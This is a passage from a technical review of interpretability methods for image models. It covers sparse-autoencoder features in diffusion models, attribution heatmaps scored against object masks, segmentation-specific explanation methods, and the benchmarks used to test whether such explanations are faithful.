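Studying images that the model generates itself again requires machine-made labels. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion's activations at the first, middle and last of its 50 steps. Three models labelled 40,000 generated images by naming the objects, locating them and drawing their masks. A sparse feature received an object's name if its IoU with the object's mask was above 0.5, a far stricter cut-off than Network Dissection's 0.04.

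With these names, Tinaz and colleagues predicted where each object in a prompt would appear in the finished image. At the first step, when the model's output still shows nothing recognisable, the predicted masks already had an IoU of about 0.26 with the machine-made masks. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the machine-made masks, which they say are often less accurate than their own predictions at the last step. That may be true, but confirming it would require human-drawn masks for a sample of the images.

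They then tried to move objects. For "dog", they added the directions of the dog features in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. Another segmentation model, CLIPSeg, scored how strongly each pixel of the result matched "dog", and the edit succeeded if the centre of these scores fell in the chosen quarter. Over ten kinds of object, the success rates were:

| Stage of the edit | Success rate |
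|---|---|
| Early | 80% |
| Middle | 35% |
| Final | 23% |
| Chance | 25% |

The features match the finished objects best at the end, when changing them no longer moves anything. A researcher who used only IoU to choose a stage would pick the one where the features influence the layout least.

The size of the difference between stages is less certain, because the strength setting was 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones. The researchers think early edits need such a high setting because some of the model's connections bypass the edited layer. The measure is also lenient, because the scores have a centre even if the image contains no dog, and the position of that centre doesn't show whether the edit damaged the rest of the image. The researchers report that middle-stage edits caused visible distortions.

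In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used masks to choose which features to change. For each of 20 objects, the segmentation model SAM 3 marked the object in images generated by SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model. Baker ranked the sparse features by how much more active they were on that object than on the other objects. He then kept the smallest set that let a linear classifier distinguish the object's patches from the background almost as well as it could with all the features. To remove the object, he multiplied these features by a negative number, which goes further than switching them off. Sparse features are never negative in normal use, so this raises a particular concern about unnatural activations.

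Baker chose the strength of the edit without generating any images, increasing it until a second linear classifier detected the object in at most 5 per cent of the patches where it had detected it before. An image classifier still recognised the object in 32 per cent of the finished images. Later layers and the text prompt can restore what the edit removed, as Baker points out, so a concept can be nearly undetectable in one layer and still appear in the picture.

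Choosing the strength by generating and scoring images worked better. The table compares Baker's method at that strength with SAeUron, an earlier method that selects features without masks.

| | Baker's method | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| Target object no longer recognised | 82.7% | 93.7% |
| Other objects still recognised in their own images | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| FID between edited and unedited images | 10.4 | 15.1 |

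Baker's method did less damage but also more often failed to remove the object. The two methods also differ in how they set the number of features, so the masks may not be the cause of either difference.

Baker used masks to select the features but measured the results with a classifier for whole images. He checked whether other objects still appeared in images made from other prompts, so if removing a horse also ruined the background, that damage would affect only the FID. Segmenting the images before and after the edit, as in GAN Dissection, would show whether the horse's surroundings had also changed.

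## Scoring heatmaps from classifiers as if they were segmentations

Ablation starts from a unit or feature, while an attribution map starts from the output and estimates how much each image position contributed to it. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map often looks like a rough segmentation of the dog, so researchers score it by comparing it with the dog's mask. These maps explain a single label for a whole image, and networks that output a mask pose further problems.

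### From a heatmap to a score

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use a protocol that later studies adopted. They compute the map for a class, stretch it to image size, and label every pixel above the map's mean as object. They then report pixel accuracy, mIoU and average precision. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly. The mIoU is the average of two IoUs, one for the object and one for the background, like the match score of Losch and colleagues. Average precision needs no threshold. In its usual form, it ranks the pixels by their value in the map and averages the precision over all levels of recall.

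Suppose a dog covers 40 of 100 patches. A map has the value 10 on the ten patches of its head, 1 on the rest of the dog and 0 elsewhere. The mean is 1.3, so thresholding at the mean labels only the head as object. Pixel accuracy is 70 per cent, the IoU is 10/40 for the dog and 60/90 for the background, and the mIoU is 0.46. Average precision is perfect, because every dog patch ranks above every background patch. The mean threshold therefore penalises maps with a few very high values, even if they rank all the pixels correctly.

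The images come from ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs in 445 categories, with the objects outlined. Most show one object near the centre.

Chefer and colleagues tested maps for ViT-base, a vision transformer trained to classify images. It computes its output from a classification token, which gathers information from the patch tokens through attention. Attention weights show how much one token takes in from another, but not whether this raises the score of a particular class. Their method therefore works backwards from the class score. It gives each attention weight a relevance R, using rules that keep the total relevance constant from layer to layer, and multiplies R by the gradient ∇A, the rate at which the class score changes with that weight. For layer b, this gives

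Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺

C = Ā_1 · Ā_2 · … · Ā_B

Heads are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The identity matrix I accounts for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. The classification token's row of C has one value per patch, and these values form the heatmap. Rollout, an older method, uses the plain attention weights instead of the product of gradient and relevance, so its map is the same for every class.

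The table compares the researchers' method with five others. The last two columns come from a test without masks, in which they removed 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured the classifier's accuracy at each step.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Average precision | Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
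|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 79.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |
| Partial LRP | 76.3 | 57.9 | 84.7 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Rollout | 73.5 | 55.4 | 84.8 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Raw attention | 67.8 | 46.4 | 80.2 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 64.4 | 40.8 | 71.6 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| LRP | 51.1 | 32.9 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes relevance back through the whole network, while partial LRP stops at the last attention layer. GradCAM weights a late layer's activations by their gradients.

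Even a random map scores well above zero. If the object covers a share p of the image, marking a random half of the pixels gives an IoU of p/(1 + p) for the object and (1 − p)/(2 − p) for the background. For p = 0.4, these average 33%, so LRP's score of 32.9% is no better than chance.

Ranking the six methods by mIoU gives the same order as the first removal test and nearly the same order as the second. This is some evidence that the mask score tracks what the network relies on, at least for these methods on one network. But rollout does much better than GradCAM, even though its map can't depend on the class. On a photograph of a dog with a ball, rollout can't show why the network predicted "dog" rather than "ball". This hardly lowers its score on ImageNet-Segmentation, because most of the images have only one prominent object.

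### Diffusion transformers

*ConceptAttention* applies the same protocol to Flux, an image generator that is also a transformer. The researchers add noise to a real photograph and run Flux on it together with extra tokens for words such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". These tokens take in information from the image patches, but the patches take in nothing from them, so the words can't change the picture. Each patch and each word then has an output vector o from the attention step, and the map is

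softmax(o_patch · o_word)

with the softmax taken over the words. The researchers average the maps from the last ten of 18 layers.

The table gives the mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation and Pascal VOC, with separate results for VOC images that contain only one class. For the full VOC set, each patch gets the word with the highest score.

| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | VOC, one class per image | VOC, all images |
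|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConceptAttention* | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learned from images without labels, and its attention map doesn't depend on any class. It still comes within two points of the best method on ImageNet-Segmentation, even though the best method receives the image's class as input. Most of the score there must come from finding the prominent object. The last column is a better test of whether a map is specific to its word. DAAM and TextSpan are almost level on images with one class, but TextSpan does far better on the full set.

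The comparison with CLIP is weaker than it appears. The original table has seven rows labelled as CLIP, but six of them match, to two decimal places, the ImageNet-Segmentation scores that Chefer and colleagues reported for ViT-base, so those six rows probably describe ViT-base instead.

The score depends heavily on which vectors are compared. Comparing the value vectors of patches and words gave an mIoU of only 29.7, although Zhang and colleagues had found that value vectors were the best for grouping patches in Stable Diffusion. These results are compatible because vectors that work well for comparing patches with each other can still work poorly for comparing patches with words.

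High scores here show that Flux's activations contain the location of objects in a form that is easy to read out, but not how Flux uses this information. The word tokens have no effect on the image, so the map can't show how the word "dog" contributed to the image.

### Maps for objects that are not in the picture

A map for the wrong word can also match the object's mask. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studies this in CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and Stable Diffusion 2. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and scores their match by cosine similarity. A "cat" map of a photograph that shows only a dog often highlights the dog.

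Their explanation is that the text vectors for different classes point in similar directions. Over all pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average cosine similarity is 0.59 and the lowest 0.10. Suppose the similarity of "cat" and "dog" is 0.6. The cat vector is then

cat = 0.6 · dog + 0.8 · u

where u has length 1 and is orthogonal to the dog vector. If the heatmap depends linearly on the text vector, it splits in the same way:

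map(cat) = 0.6 · map(dog) + 0.8 · map(u)

The first term highlights the dog. Linearity is only approximate for several of the methods. The measured correlation between text similarity and the strength of the wrong map is between 0.18 and 0.35, so text similarity explains only a small part of the variation.

The proposed correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), keeps only u. From a list of other concepts, it finds the one most similar to the target vector and removes the direction they share. It repeats this with what remains, so the final vector is orthogonal to every concept OSP picked. In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote 40 concepts for each class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower terms. OSP skips concepts that are too close to the target, since removing those would remove the target too.

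Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP with five heatmap methods on ImageNet-Segmentation. For each image, they made one map for the correct class and one for an absent class, and scored both against the object's mask. The absent-class map should score low. The AUROC combines the two maps by measuring the probability that a random object pixel in the correct-class map has a higher value than a random pixel from either the background of that map or any part of the absent-class map, so chance is 50 per cent.

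| Method and model | mIoU, correct class | mIoU, absent class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.7 → 61.3 | 40.9 → 40.7 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | 49.5 → 51.2 | 37.3 → 34.7 | 74.4 → 74.7 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | 48.7 → 51.3 | 44.9 → 43.0 | 77.6 → 80.1 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | 37.7 → 39.6 | 36.7 → 38.5 | 55.5 → 62.6 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 40.1 → 48.0 | 33.3 → 36.6 | 52.7 → 67.7 |
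| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | 50.0 → 52.1 | 40.0 → 38.5 | 80.5 → 83.5 |
| GradCAM, CLIP | 44.7 → 51.4 | 33.8 → 34.2 | 65.4 → 71.8 |
| GradCAM, SigLIP | 38.7 → 43.3 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 67.1 → 73.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.7 → 66.3 | 59.5 → 59.0 | 83.1 → 85.5 |

The scores before correction are perhaps the more important result. DAAM had the highest mIoU for the correct class, but its score fell only six points when the word was wrong. An mIoU of 60 on this dataset can therefore come from a map that explains the wrong class.

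OSP raised the AUROC in all nine cases. But the mIoU for absent classes fell in only five cases and rose in four, and on average it rose slightly. By this measure, OSP mostly sharpened the maps for objects that were present and did little to suppress the maps for absent ones.

Some of the improvement in mIoU may also come from tuning. Bilgiç and colleagues chose the threshold, the number of concepts and the similarity limit separately for each method and model, using 20 images and an objective built from the reported scores. The original maps apparently didn't get the tuned thresholds, because their scores stay the same across concept lists even where those thresholds differ. Average precision and AUROC are safer to compare because they need no threshold. Averaged over the nine cases, they rose by 2.6 and 4.9 points. The effect of OSP also depends on the list of concepts. With ImageNet's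 class names in place of Gemini's concepts, OSP lowered the mIoU of LeGrad on CLIP from 58.7 to 55.3.

If CLIP's vectors for "cat" and "dog" overlap, the dog's pixels raise CLIP's score for "cat", so a map that highlights them describes that score correctly, even if it looks odd. OSP replaces the cat vector with u, so the corrected map explains the similarity to u rather than CLIP's score for "cat".

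Bilgiç and colleagues tested how faithful the maps were to the original score by adding or blurring pixels in order of importance. They subtracted the result for blurring from the result for adding, so a larger difference is better. With OSP, this difference rose from 0.6 to 2.6 for AttentionCAM, from 4.0 to 5.1 for GradCAM and from 5.2 to 5.7 for CheferCAM, and stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad. OSP doesn't seem to make the maps less faithful, but LeGrad's maps became no more faithful even though they matched the masks better.

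They also ran a study in which 200 participants judged 1,500 heatmaps, made from 50 Pascal VOC and COCO photographs with three classes per photograph and five methods, each with and without OSP. Participants saw a map without its text prompt and chose which of two objects in the picture the model was focusing on, or "none of them". Four people judged each map. OSP significantly improved their accuracy, their confidence and the rating they gave the map after learning the correct answer. However, OSP's list of concepts in this study contained only the two objects in the picture and one absent object, so it was tailored to the participants' choice. A user with an unfamiliar image couldn't easily do the same. The study also measured whether people can tell which word produced a map, not whether the map shows what the model relied on.

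### Why the object's mask may not be the evidence

All these mask scores treat the object's outline as the right answer. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object that a classifier of natural photographs may rely on the background or on only part of the object. They cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty green landscape "herd of sheep".

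In the example with 100 patches, suppose the classifier recognises the dog only by its head. A faithful map marks the ten head patches and gets an mIoU of 0.46, less than rollout's average on ImageNet-Segmentation. If the classifier relies on the grass around the dog, the faithful map gets 0, as in the example of the boat recognised by its water. A person who has never seen the classifier would get 1 by outlining the dog.

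In a similar case with real networks, DINO's attention map has an mIoU of 69.4, while the best map computed from ViT-base has 62.0. A researcher who presented DINO's map as an explanation of ViT-base's output would therefore score higher than every method that examined ViT-base. Testing on more images wouldn't average out the error, because it always favors methods that highlight the whole object when the classifier uses only part of it.

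Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the few places that determine the label, and write that they aim to do well on the accepted benchmarks. They use the removal tests to guard against a map that is merely a good segmentation. But Arras and colleagues point out that removing pixels can produce unnatural inputs. The same problem arises when researchers set units to zero.

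Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, reject whole-object segmentation as a goal. They study systems in which one network selects part of the image and a classifier sees only the selected part. The aim is to keep no more than the classifier needs, so they call a perfect segmentation of the object "neither necessary nor desirable". If m is the selected region and m* the object's mask, they score

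|m ∩ m*| / |m|

which is precision without recall. A selection that covers half a clock face can get full marks.

This removes the penalty for using only part of an object, but an unfaithful selection can still score well. One test of a method called COMET on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, also gave its classifier the inverted masks.

| Selection on ImageNet-9 | Share of selection on the object | Classifier accuracy |
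|---|---|---|
| COMET | 63.7% | 94.1% |
| COMET, inverted | 24.2% | 94.3% |
| Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method | 69.3% | 94.4% |
| Random or evenly spaced pixels | 38.5% | 93.9% |

COMET selects mostly object pixels, but the classifier does just as well when the selected pixels are mostly background, because COMET dims unselected pixels instead of deleting them. A dimmed pixel looks black to a person, but its value still contains information the network can use.

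Vandenhirtz and Vogt delete pixels completely and select whole regions of similar colour. They avoid selecting single pixels because, as the last row shows, a regular grid that keeps 30 per cent of the pixels leaves accuracy almost unchanged without showing which parts of the image matter. They also insert pixels into a black image in order of importance. On ten COCO classes, COMET's top 40 per cent of pixels recovered the original prediction only 60 per cent of the time, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt's method needed fewer pixels. Precision against the mask still counts all background evidence as an error, so they repeated the comparison on partly synthetic images designed to contain no such evidence and reached the same conclusions.

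### Rendered scenes with known evidence

Arras and colleagues go further by using scenes in which the task determines where the evidence is. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The objects vary in shape, size, colour and material. A network receives an image and a question, such as "What colour is the small metal cube?", and chooses one of 28 answers.

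The correct heatmap depends on the question. If the next question is about a sphere in the same image, the heatmap should highlight the sphere, so a method that always highlights the most prominent object fails. The software that generates the questions also records which objects are needed to answer them, and the renderer supplies masks for those objects. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions with one relevant object each and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several. The images are of the same kind as the training images, with nothing removed.

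Arras and colleagues use two scores. If R_p is the relevance at pixel p, after pooling the colour channels into one non-negative value, then

relevance mass accuracy = Σ R_p over the mask / Σ R_p over the image

For relevance rank accuracy, let K be the number of pixels in the mask:

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the K most relevant pixels that lie in the mask) / K

These scores were designed so that a map can score well without filling the object. Mass accuracy achieves this, but rank accuracy does so only partly. Suppose the cube covers 200 pixels, and a map puts 80 per cent of its relevance on 50 of them, none on the other 150, and a little on every background pixel. Mass accuracy is 0.8, but rank accuracy is only 0.25 because the top 200 pixels include 150 from the background.

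Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on a Relation Network, a model built to compare pairs of objects. They report that some of their findings contradict earlier comparisons of heatmap methods.

A ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another, so a ranking from CLEVR-XAI shouldn't be used to choose a method for a transformer. LRP was no better than chance for ViT-base on ImageNet-Segmentation, and Chefer and colleagues give reasons specific to transformers. The standard LRP rules assume ReLU, which transformers usually replace with functions that can be negative, and the connections around attention layers cause numerical problems.

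The masks in CLEVR-XAI show which objects a correct answer depends on, but the network may use other pixels too. To find the small metal cube, it may have to rule out the large one. If the correct answer to "Is there a purple sphere?" is "no", there is no sphere to highlight, and every object is relevant in some sense. An object's shadow also reveals its shape but lies outside its mask. Most importantly, the grey surface removes the kind of background clue that causes problems in photographs, so a method that does well on these scenes could still fail to show that a classifier recognises cows by grass.

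*FunnyBirds* (2023) lets researchers measure what the network depends on. It contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, with pixel labels for five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because software draws the birds, researchers can render the same bird without its beak, leaving a natural-looking background where the beak was. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one can't turn it into another species.

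Here the researcher uses the labels to divide the heatmap into parts, not as the correct answer, and compares each part's relevance score with the effect of removing that part. If removing the beak lowers the species score by 0.5 and removing the tail lowers it by 0.1, a faithful map should give the beak more relevance than the tail. A map that covers the whole bird evenly would fail this test, even though it would match the bird's outline perfectly.

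The test is fair only if the classifier has seen incomplete birds in training. Parts, like units, can also be redundant. If either the beak or the wings are enough to identify a species, removing only one changes nothing, and a map that correctly highlights both would seem wrong. Removing both together would reveal the redundancy, and five parts give only 31 combinations to try. A photograph of a real street has no such short list of parts, and it can't be rendered again with a part such as the pavement removed.

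## Explaining the output of a segmentation network

A segmentation network gives each class a score at every pixel, whereas an image classifier gives each class one score for the whole image. For a Cityscapes photograph of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels and 19 classes, that means about 40 million scores. To make an attribution map, a researcher must therefore choose whether to explain the scores for one pixel, one object or a whole class. For an object or a class, they must also choose whether to take its pixels from the network's prediction or from the human labels, since the two differ wherever the network is wrong.

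Object masks are an even weaker test of heatmaps for segmentation networks than for classifiers, because a segmentation network already outputs a mask. A heatmap that copied this mask would match the labels as well as the network does, but it would reveal nothing about how the network found the object.

### Seg-Grad-CAM

GradCAM explains a classifier by weighting a layer's activation maps by their average gradients. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted it to segmentation by replacing the single class score with a sum over a chosen region R:

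Y = Σ y_c(i, j) over the pixels (i, j) in R

α_k = (1/N) Σ ∂Y/∂A_k(u, v) over all N positions (u, v)

L_c(u, v) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k(u, v))

Here y_c is the network's score for class c before the softmax, A_k is the activation map of channel k, and L_c is the heatmap. R can be a single pixel, an object or the whole image.

The researchers tested the method on a U-Net trained on Cityscapes. A U-Net shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. The coarsest layers gave the most informative heatmaps. Heatmaps from later layers looked more and more like the output mask.

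The formula shows why. Suppose only one linear layer follows the chosen activation maps, so that

y_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j) + b

Changing A_k at one position then changes the score only at that position, by w_k times the change. The average gradient is α_k = w_k · |R|/N, where |R| is the number of pixels in R, and the heatmap becomes

L_c = ReLU((|R|/N) · (y_c − b))

This is the network's own score map, shifted by a constant and rescaled. The choice of R affects only the map's brightness, so a heatmap for one pixel of a car looks the same as a heatmap for every pixel in the image.

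*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses nearly this set-up. It sums the scores over the predicted polyp and computes gradients at the last decoder layer, aiming to highlight what contributes to the segmentation rather than background artefacts. But if only a linear layer comes after that layer, the heatmap would highlight the predicted polyp even when the network had relied on an artefact elsewhere in the image.

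In the coarse layers, the heatmap can differ from the mask. Vinogradova and colleagues found that the heatmap for the class "sky" highlighted a tree most strongly, and they suggest that trees help the network recognise sky. They may be right, but the averaging step can also highlight places that have no effect on the output. Suppose a single channel has two positions, P and Q. Its value is 5 at P, where the gradient is 0, and 1 at Q, where the gradient is 2. The average gradient is 1, so the heatmap has the value 5 at P and 1 at Q, although small changes at P don't affect the output. Vinogradova and colleagues also note that a heatmap for one pixel can extend beyond the part of the image that the network can use for that pixel.

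*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes the same criticism and proposes a version based on HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example, P would get 0 and Q would get 2. This version doesn't solve the problem in the last layer, where the result would be the network's scores (minus the constant) inside R and zero outside it.

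### Finding a planted bias

Vinogradova and colleagues did not test their heatmaps numerically, but said that they planned to do so on synthetic data. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, had already built such a dataset for their own method. Grid saliency looks for the surroundings that a prediction depends on. It keeps the object in R visible, replaces everything else with a constant colour, and then restores as little of the surroundings as possible until the class score returns to its original level. The saliency map S, with values between 0 and 1, minimises

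λ · ΣS + average over R of max(f_c(x) − f_c(x_S), 0)

x_S = S · x + (1 − S) · x_R

where x is the original image, x_R is the image with only the object left, and f_c is the network's prediction for class c. Suppose the score for "rider" is 0.9 in the full photograph and 0.3 without the surroundings. If restoring the bicycle brings it back to 0.9, the map will highlight the bicycle and leave out the buildings, because each restored area adds to the penalty λ · ΣS. The map can't simply repeat the object's mask, since the object is visible from the start and highlighting it gains nothing.

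Each synthetic image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background whose upper and lower halves have different textures. The network has to segment and identify the digit. To plant a bias, Hoyer and colleagues paired one digit with one background texture, which they placed at random in either half. With a strong bias, the texture appears in every image of that digit and in no others. With a weak bias, it still appears in every image of that digit but also in some images of other digits. They used all 50 pairs of ten digits and five textures.

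Before looking at any heatmap, the researchers looked for evidence that the networks had learned to rely on the bias. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the biased digit fell clearly, and it fell more for the strong bias.

They then measured how much saliency lay outside the digit and what share of it fell in the half with the planted texture. Random guessing would put 50 per cent there. Grid saliency put more than 90 per cent there for both weak and strong biases. Three gradient methods, smoothed to the same resolution, stayed near 50 per cent. One of them, Integrated Gradients, responded more strongly to biased digits but also highlighted the background of unbiased ones.

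This is good evidence that grid saliency can find a context the network relies on. The task was fairly easy, however, because each map had only 4 by 4 cells and the correct answer was always half the image. The method also finds only evidence for a prediction. Networks with a bias for the digit nine became worse at segmenting fours on unbiased images, probably because the texture associated with nine counted against "four". The saliency maps did not show this.

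Hoyer and colleagues used the Cityscapes pixel labels to count which classes the highlighted surroundings belonged to. The table shows two of these classes for people on and off bicycles and motorcycles.

| Correct class | Predicted class | Share of saliency on bicycles | Share on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
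| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The network seems to use bicycles to distinguish riders from pedestrians. But for the misclassified riders, the table doesn't show whether the bicycle had no effect or was hidden or absent. Removing the bicycles from photographs of correctly labelled riders would test more directly whether the network relies on them. The researchers show a similar test on one COCO photograph, in which a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly.

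### Deleting and inserting pixels

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, compared four methods on Pascal VOC and SBD, another set of photographs with object masks. They used three trained networks: DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP. For each photograph, they took the most common object class and its human-drawn mask R, and computed s, the average probability that the network gives to this class inside R. They then replaced the 20 per cent of pixels in R with the highest heatmap values by a mean value and measured

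deletion drop = (s − s_deleted)/s

If s falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the relative drop is 0.25. The insertion test started with an image in which every pixel had the mean value and restored the same 20 per cent of pixels.

Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM both use gradients. Seg-XRes-CAM multiplies them by the activations position by position. Region Intervention Attribution (RIA) covers one cell of a grid at a time and measures how much s falls. Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), the researchers' own method, combines the maps from Seg-XRes-CAM and RIA.

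| Method | Deletion drop | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | Lower than DEA | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | Lower than DEA | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| RIA | Highest | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| DEA | Second | 0.114 | 0.074 |

Deleting the pixels that RIA ranks highest lowered the class probability most, even though other methods' maps look more focused. RIA's maps are blocky and lose detail inside the object. Seg-XRes-CAM's maps have finer detail and changed least when the researchers slightly altered the image, but deleting their top pixels lowered the probability less. Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map that did not depend on the network at all could be perfectly stable.

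RIA also has a built-in advantage in the deletion test. It chooses pixels by covering them and measuring s, and the test covers the chosen pixels and measures s again. DEA shares some of this advantage because it includes RIA's map.

The insertion test nearly reverses the ranking. Sakib and colleagues say it favours broader maps, so they treat it as a secondary measure. But the two tests can also give different results when evidence is redundant. If either a dog's head or its body is enough, as with the redundant bird parts in *FunnyBirds*, a map that highlights only the head fails the deletion test but passes the insertion test.

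Pixels outside the object are a larger problem. Sakib and colleagues also delete the top 20 per cent of pixels outside R and count any change in s as unwanted "leakage". This penalises a map that correctly highlights a bicycle as evidence for "rider".

The largest leakage value was for Seg-XRes-CAM on DeepLabV3, where the average change was about 2.57 times the original s. A probability can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so in at least some photographs deleting pixels outside the object must have greatly raised the probability. Those pixels may have been evidence against the class, or the covered image may have been too unnatural for the result to mean much. Dividing by s also exaggerates changes where the network had almost missed the object.

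### Few-shot segmentation and the mask baseline

In few-shot segmentation, the user defines a new class with a few example photographs and their masks, called the support set. The network then finds the same class in another photograph, the query. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) introduces AffEx, a method for finding which support pixels a prediction depends on. Many of these networks compute how similar each query position is to each support position, and AffEx turns these similarities into a heatmap. For each query position, a softmax converts the similarities into shares. AffEx then measures how much of each support pixel's total share comes from the query region being explained, and makes the value negative for pixels outside the support mask.

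To test a heatmap, they kept only the top 1 per cent of support pixels and measured how many points of mIoU the network lost. As a baseline that any useful explanation should beat, they used the support mask with a little random noise added. The table shows the losses on Pascal VOC with one support photograph, where lower is better.

| Heatmap | DCAMA | DMTNet | INSID3 | SANSA | GF-SAM | Matcher |
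|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.7 | 35.8 | 60.4 | 72.6 | 40.8 | 51.5 |
| Noisy copy of the mask | 33.6 | 31.0 | 45.3 | 56.6 | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 50.1 | 33.3 | – | 60.3 | – | – |
| XRAI (gradients over regions) | 37.5 | 20.6 | – | 43.7 | – | – |
| LIME (removes regions at random) | 32.6 | 18.9 | 48.1 | 64.4 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| AffEx | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 34.7 | 41.6 |

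Plain gradients did worse than the mask copy in all three networks where the researchers could compute them. De Marinis and colleagues say most standard methods can't beat the copy, but with five support photographs, every gradient method they tested on DMTNet and SANSA beat it on this measure.

AffEx did best in the first four networks but lost to the mask copy in GF-SAM and Matcher. Those two use the similarities only to place points on the query, and a separate decoder then segments the whole object around the points. To check whether this explains the result, the researchers lowered the strongest half of the similarities inside the mask. DCAMA lost 58 per cent of its mIoU and INSID3 lost 83 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for GF-SAM and 24 per cent for Matcher. This is direct evidence that DCAMA and INSID3 rely more on these similarities.

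They also gradually deleted and inserted support pixels and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. AffEx came first in five of eight combinations of network and dataset, and the noisy mask copy came first in the other three. The mask is part of the input here, so it does influence the prediction. But the result shows that a map made without examining the network can come first in a deletion and insertion test. Sakib and colleagues' comparison would be more informative if it included such a baseline.

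### Asking people about prototypes

*PiPS*, by Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), explains a segmentation with example patches from the training images. Like Bau and colleagues' rotation test, it rotates the activations without changing the output. PiPS applies the rotation before the last linear layer and learns it so that each new channel is active in a small, compact area. For each predicted object, it then shows where a channel is most active and the training patches that activate the same channel.

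PiPS searches only inside the predicted mask, so its explanations always fall on the object and would never show the bicycle as a reason for "rider". It also looks for strong activations without considering the channel's weight for the predicted class, so it could show a channel with almost no effect on the prediction. Since the last layer is linear, multiplying each activation by its weight would identify such channels.

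Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people to rate explanations of Pascal VOC photographs from 1 to 5.

| Question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Does the training patch look like something in the photograph? | 3.15 |
| Do the patches for one channel show a consistent idea? | 3.56 |
| Is the feature actually visible in the photograph? | 3.60 |

All three means were significantly above 3, but a rating of 3 on the first question meant "partially similar", so a mean of 3.15 is a modest result. The significance tests also seem to have treated each rating as independent, because the reported test statistics range from 3,410.5 to 5,923, and 26 values could give at most 351. Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the borderline result for the first question (p = 0.043) is doubtful.

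Participants did not rate explanations from other methods on these questions. More importantly, they could find the patches similar and coherent whether or not the network used the channels.

### Testing concepts at every pixel

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which concept it represents. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a named concept affects a class. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept and fit a linear classifier to their activations, which gives a direction v in activation space. They then compute how the class score changes when the activations move slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of samples for which the class score rises. When the network is an image classifier, each photograph is one sample.

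*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies TCAV to a network that detects lost cargo on roads, treating each pixel as a sample. If moving the network's activations towards "shadow" raises the road score at 700 of 1,000 road pixels, the TCAV score is 0.7.

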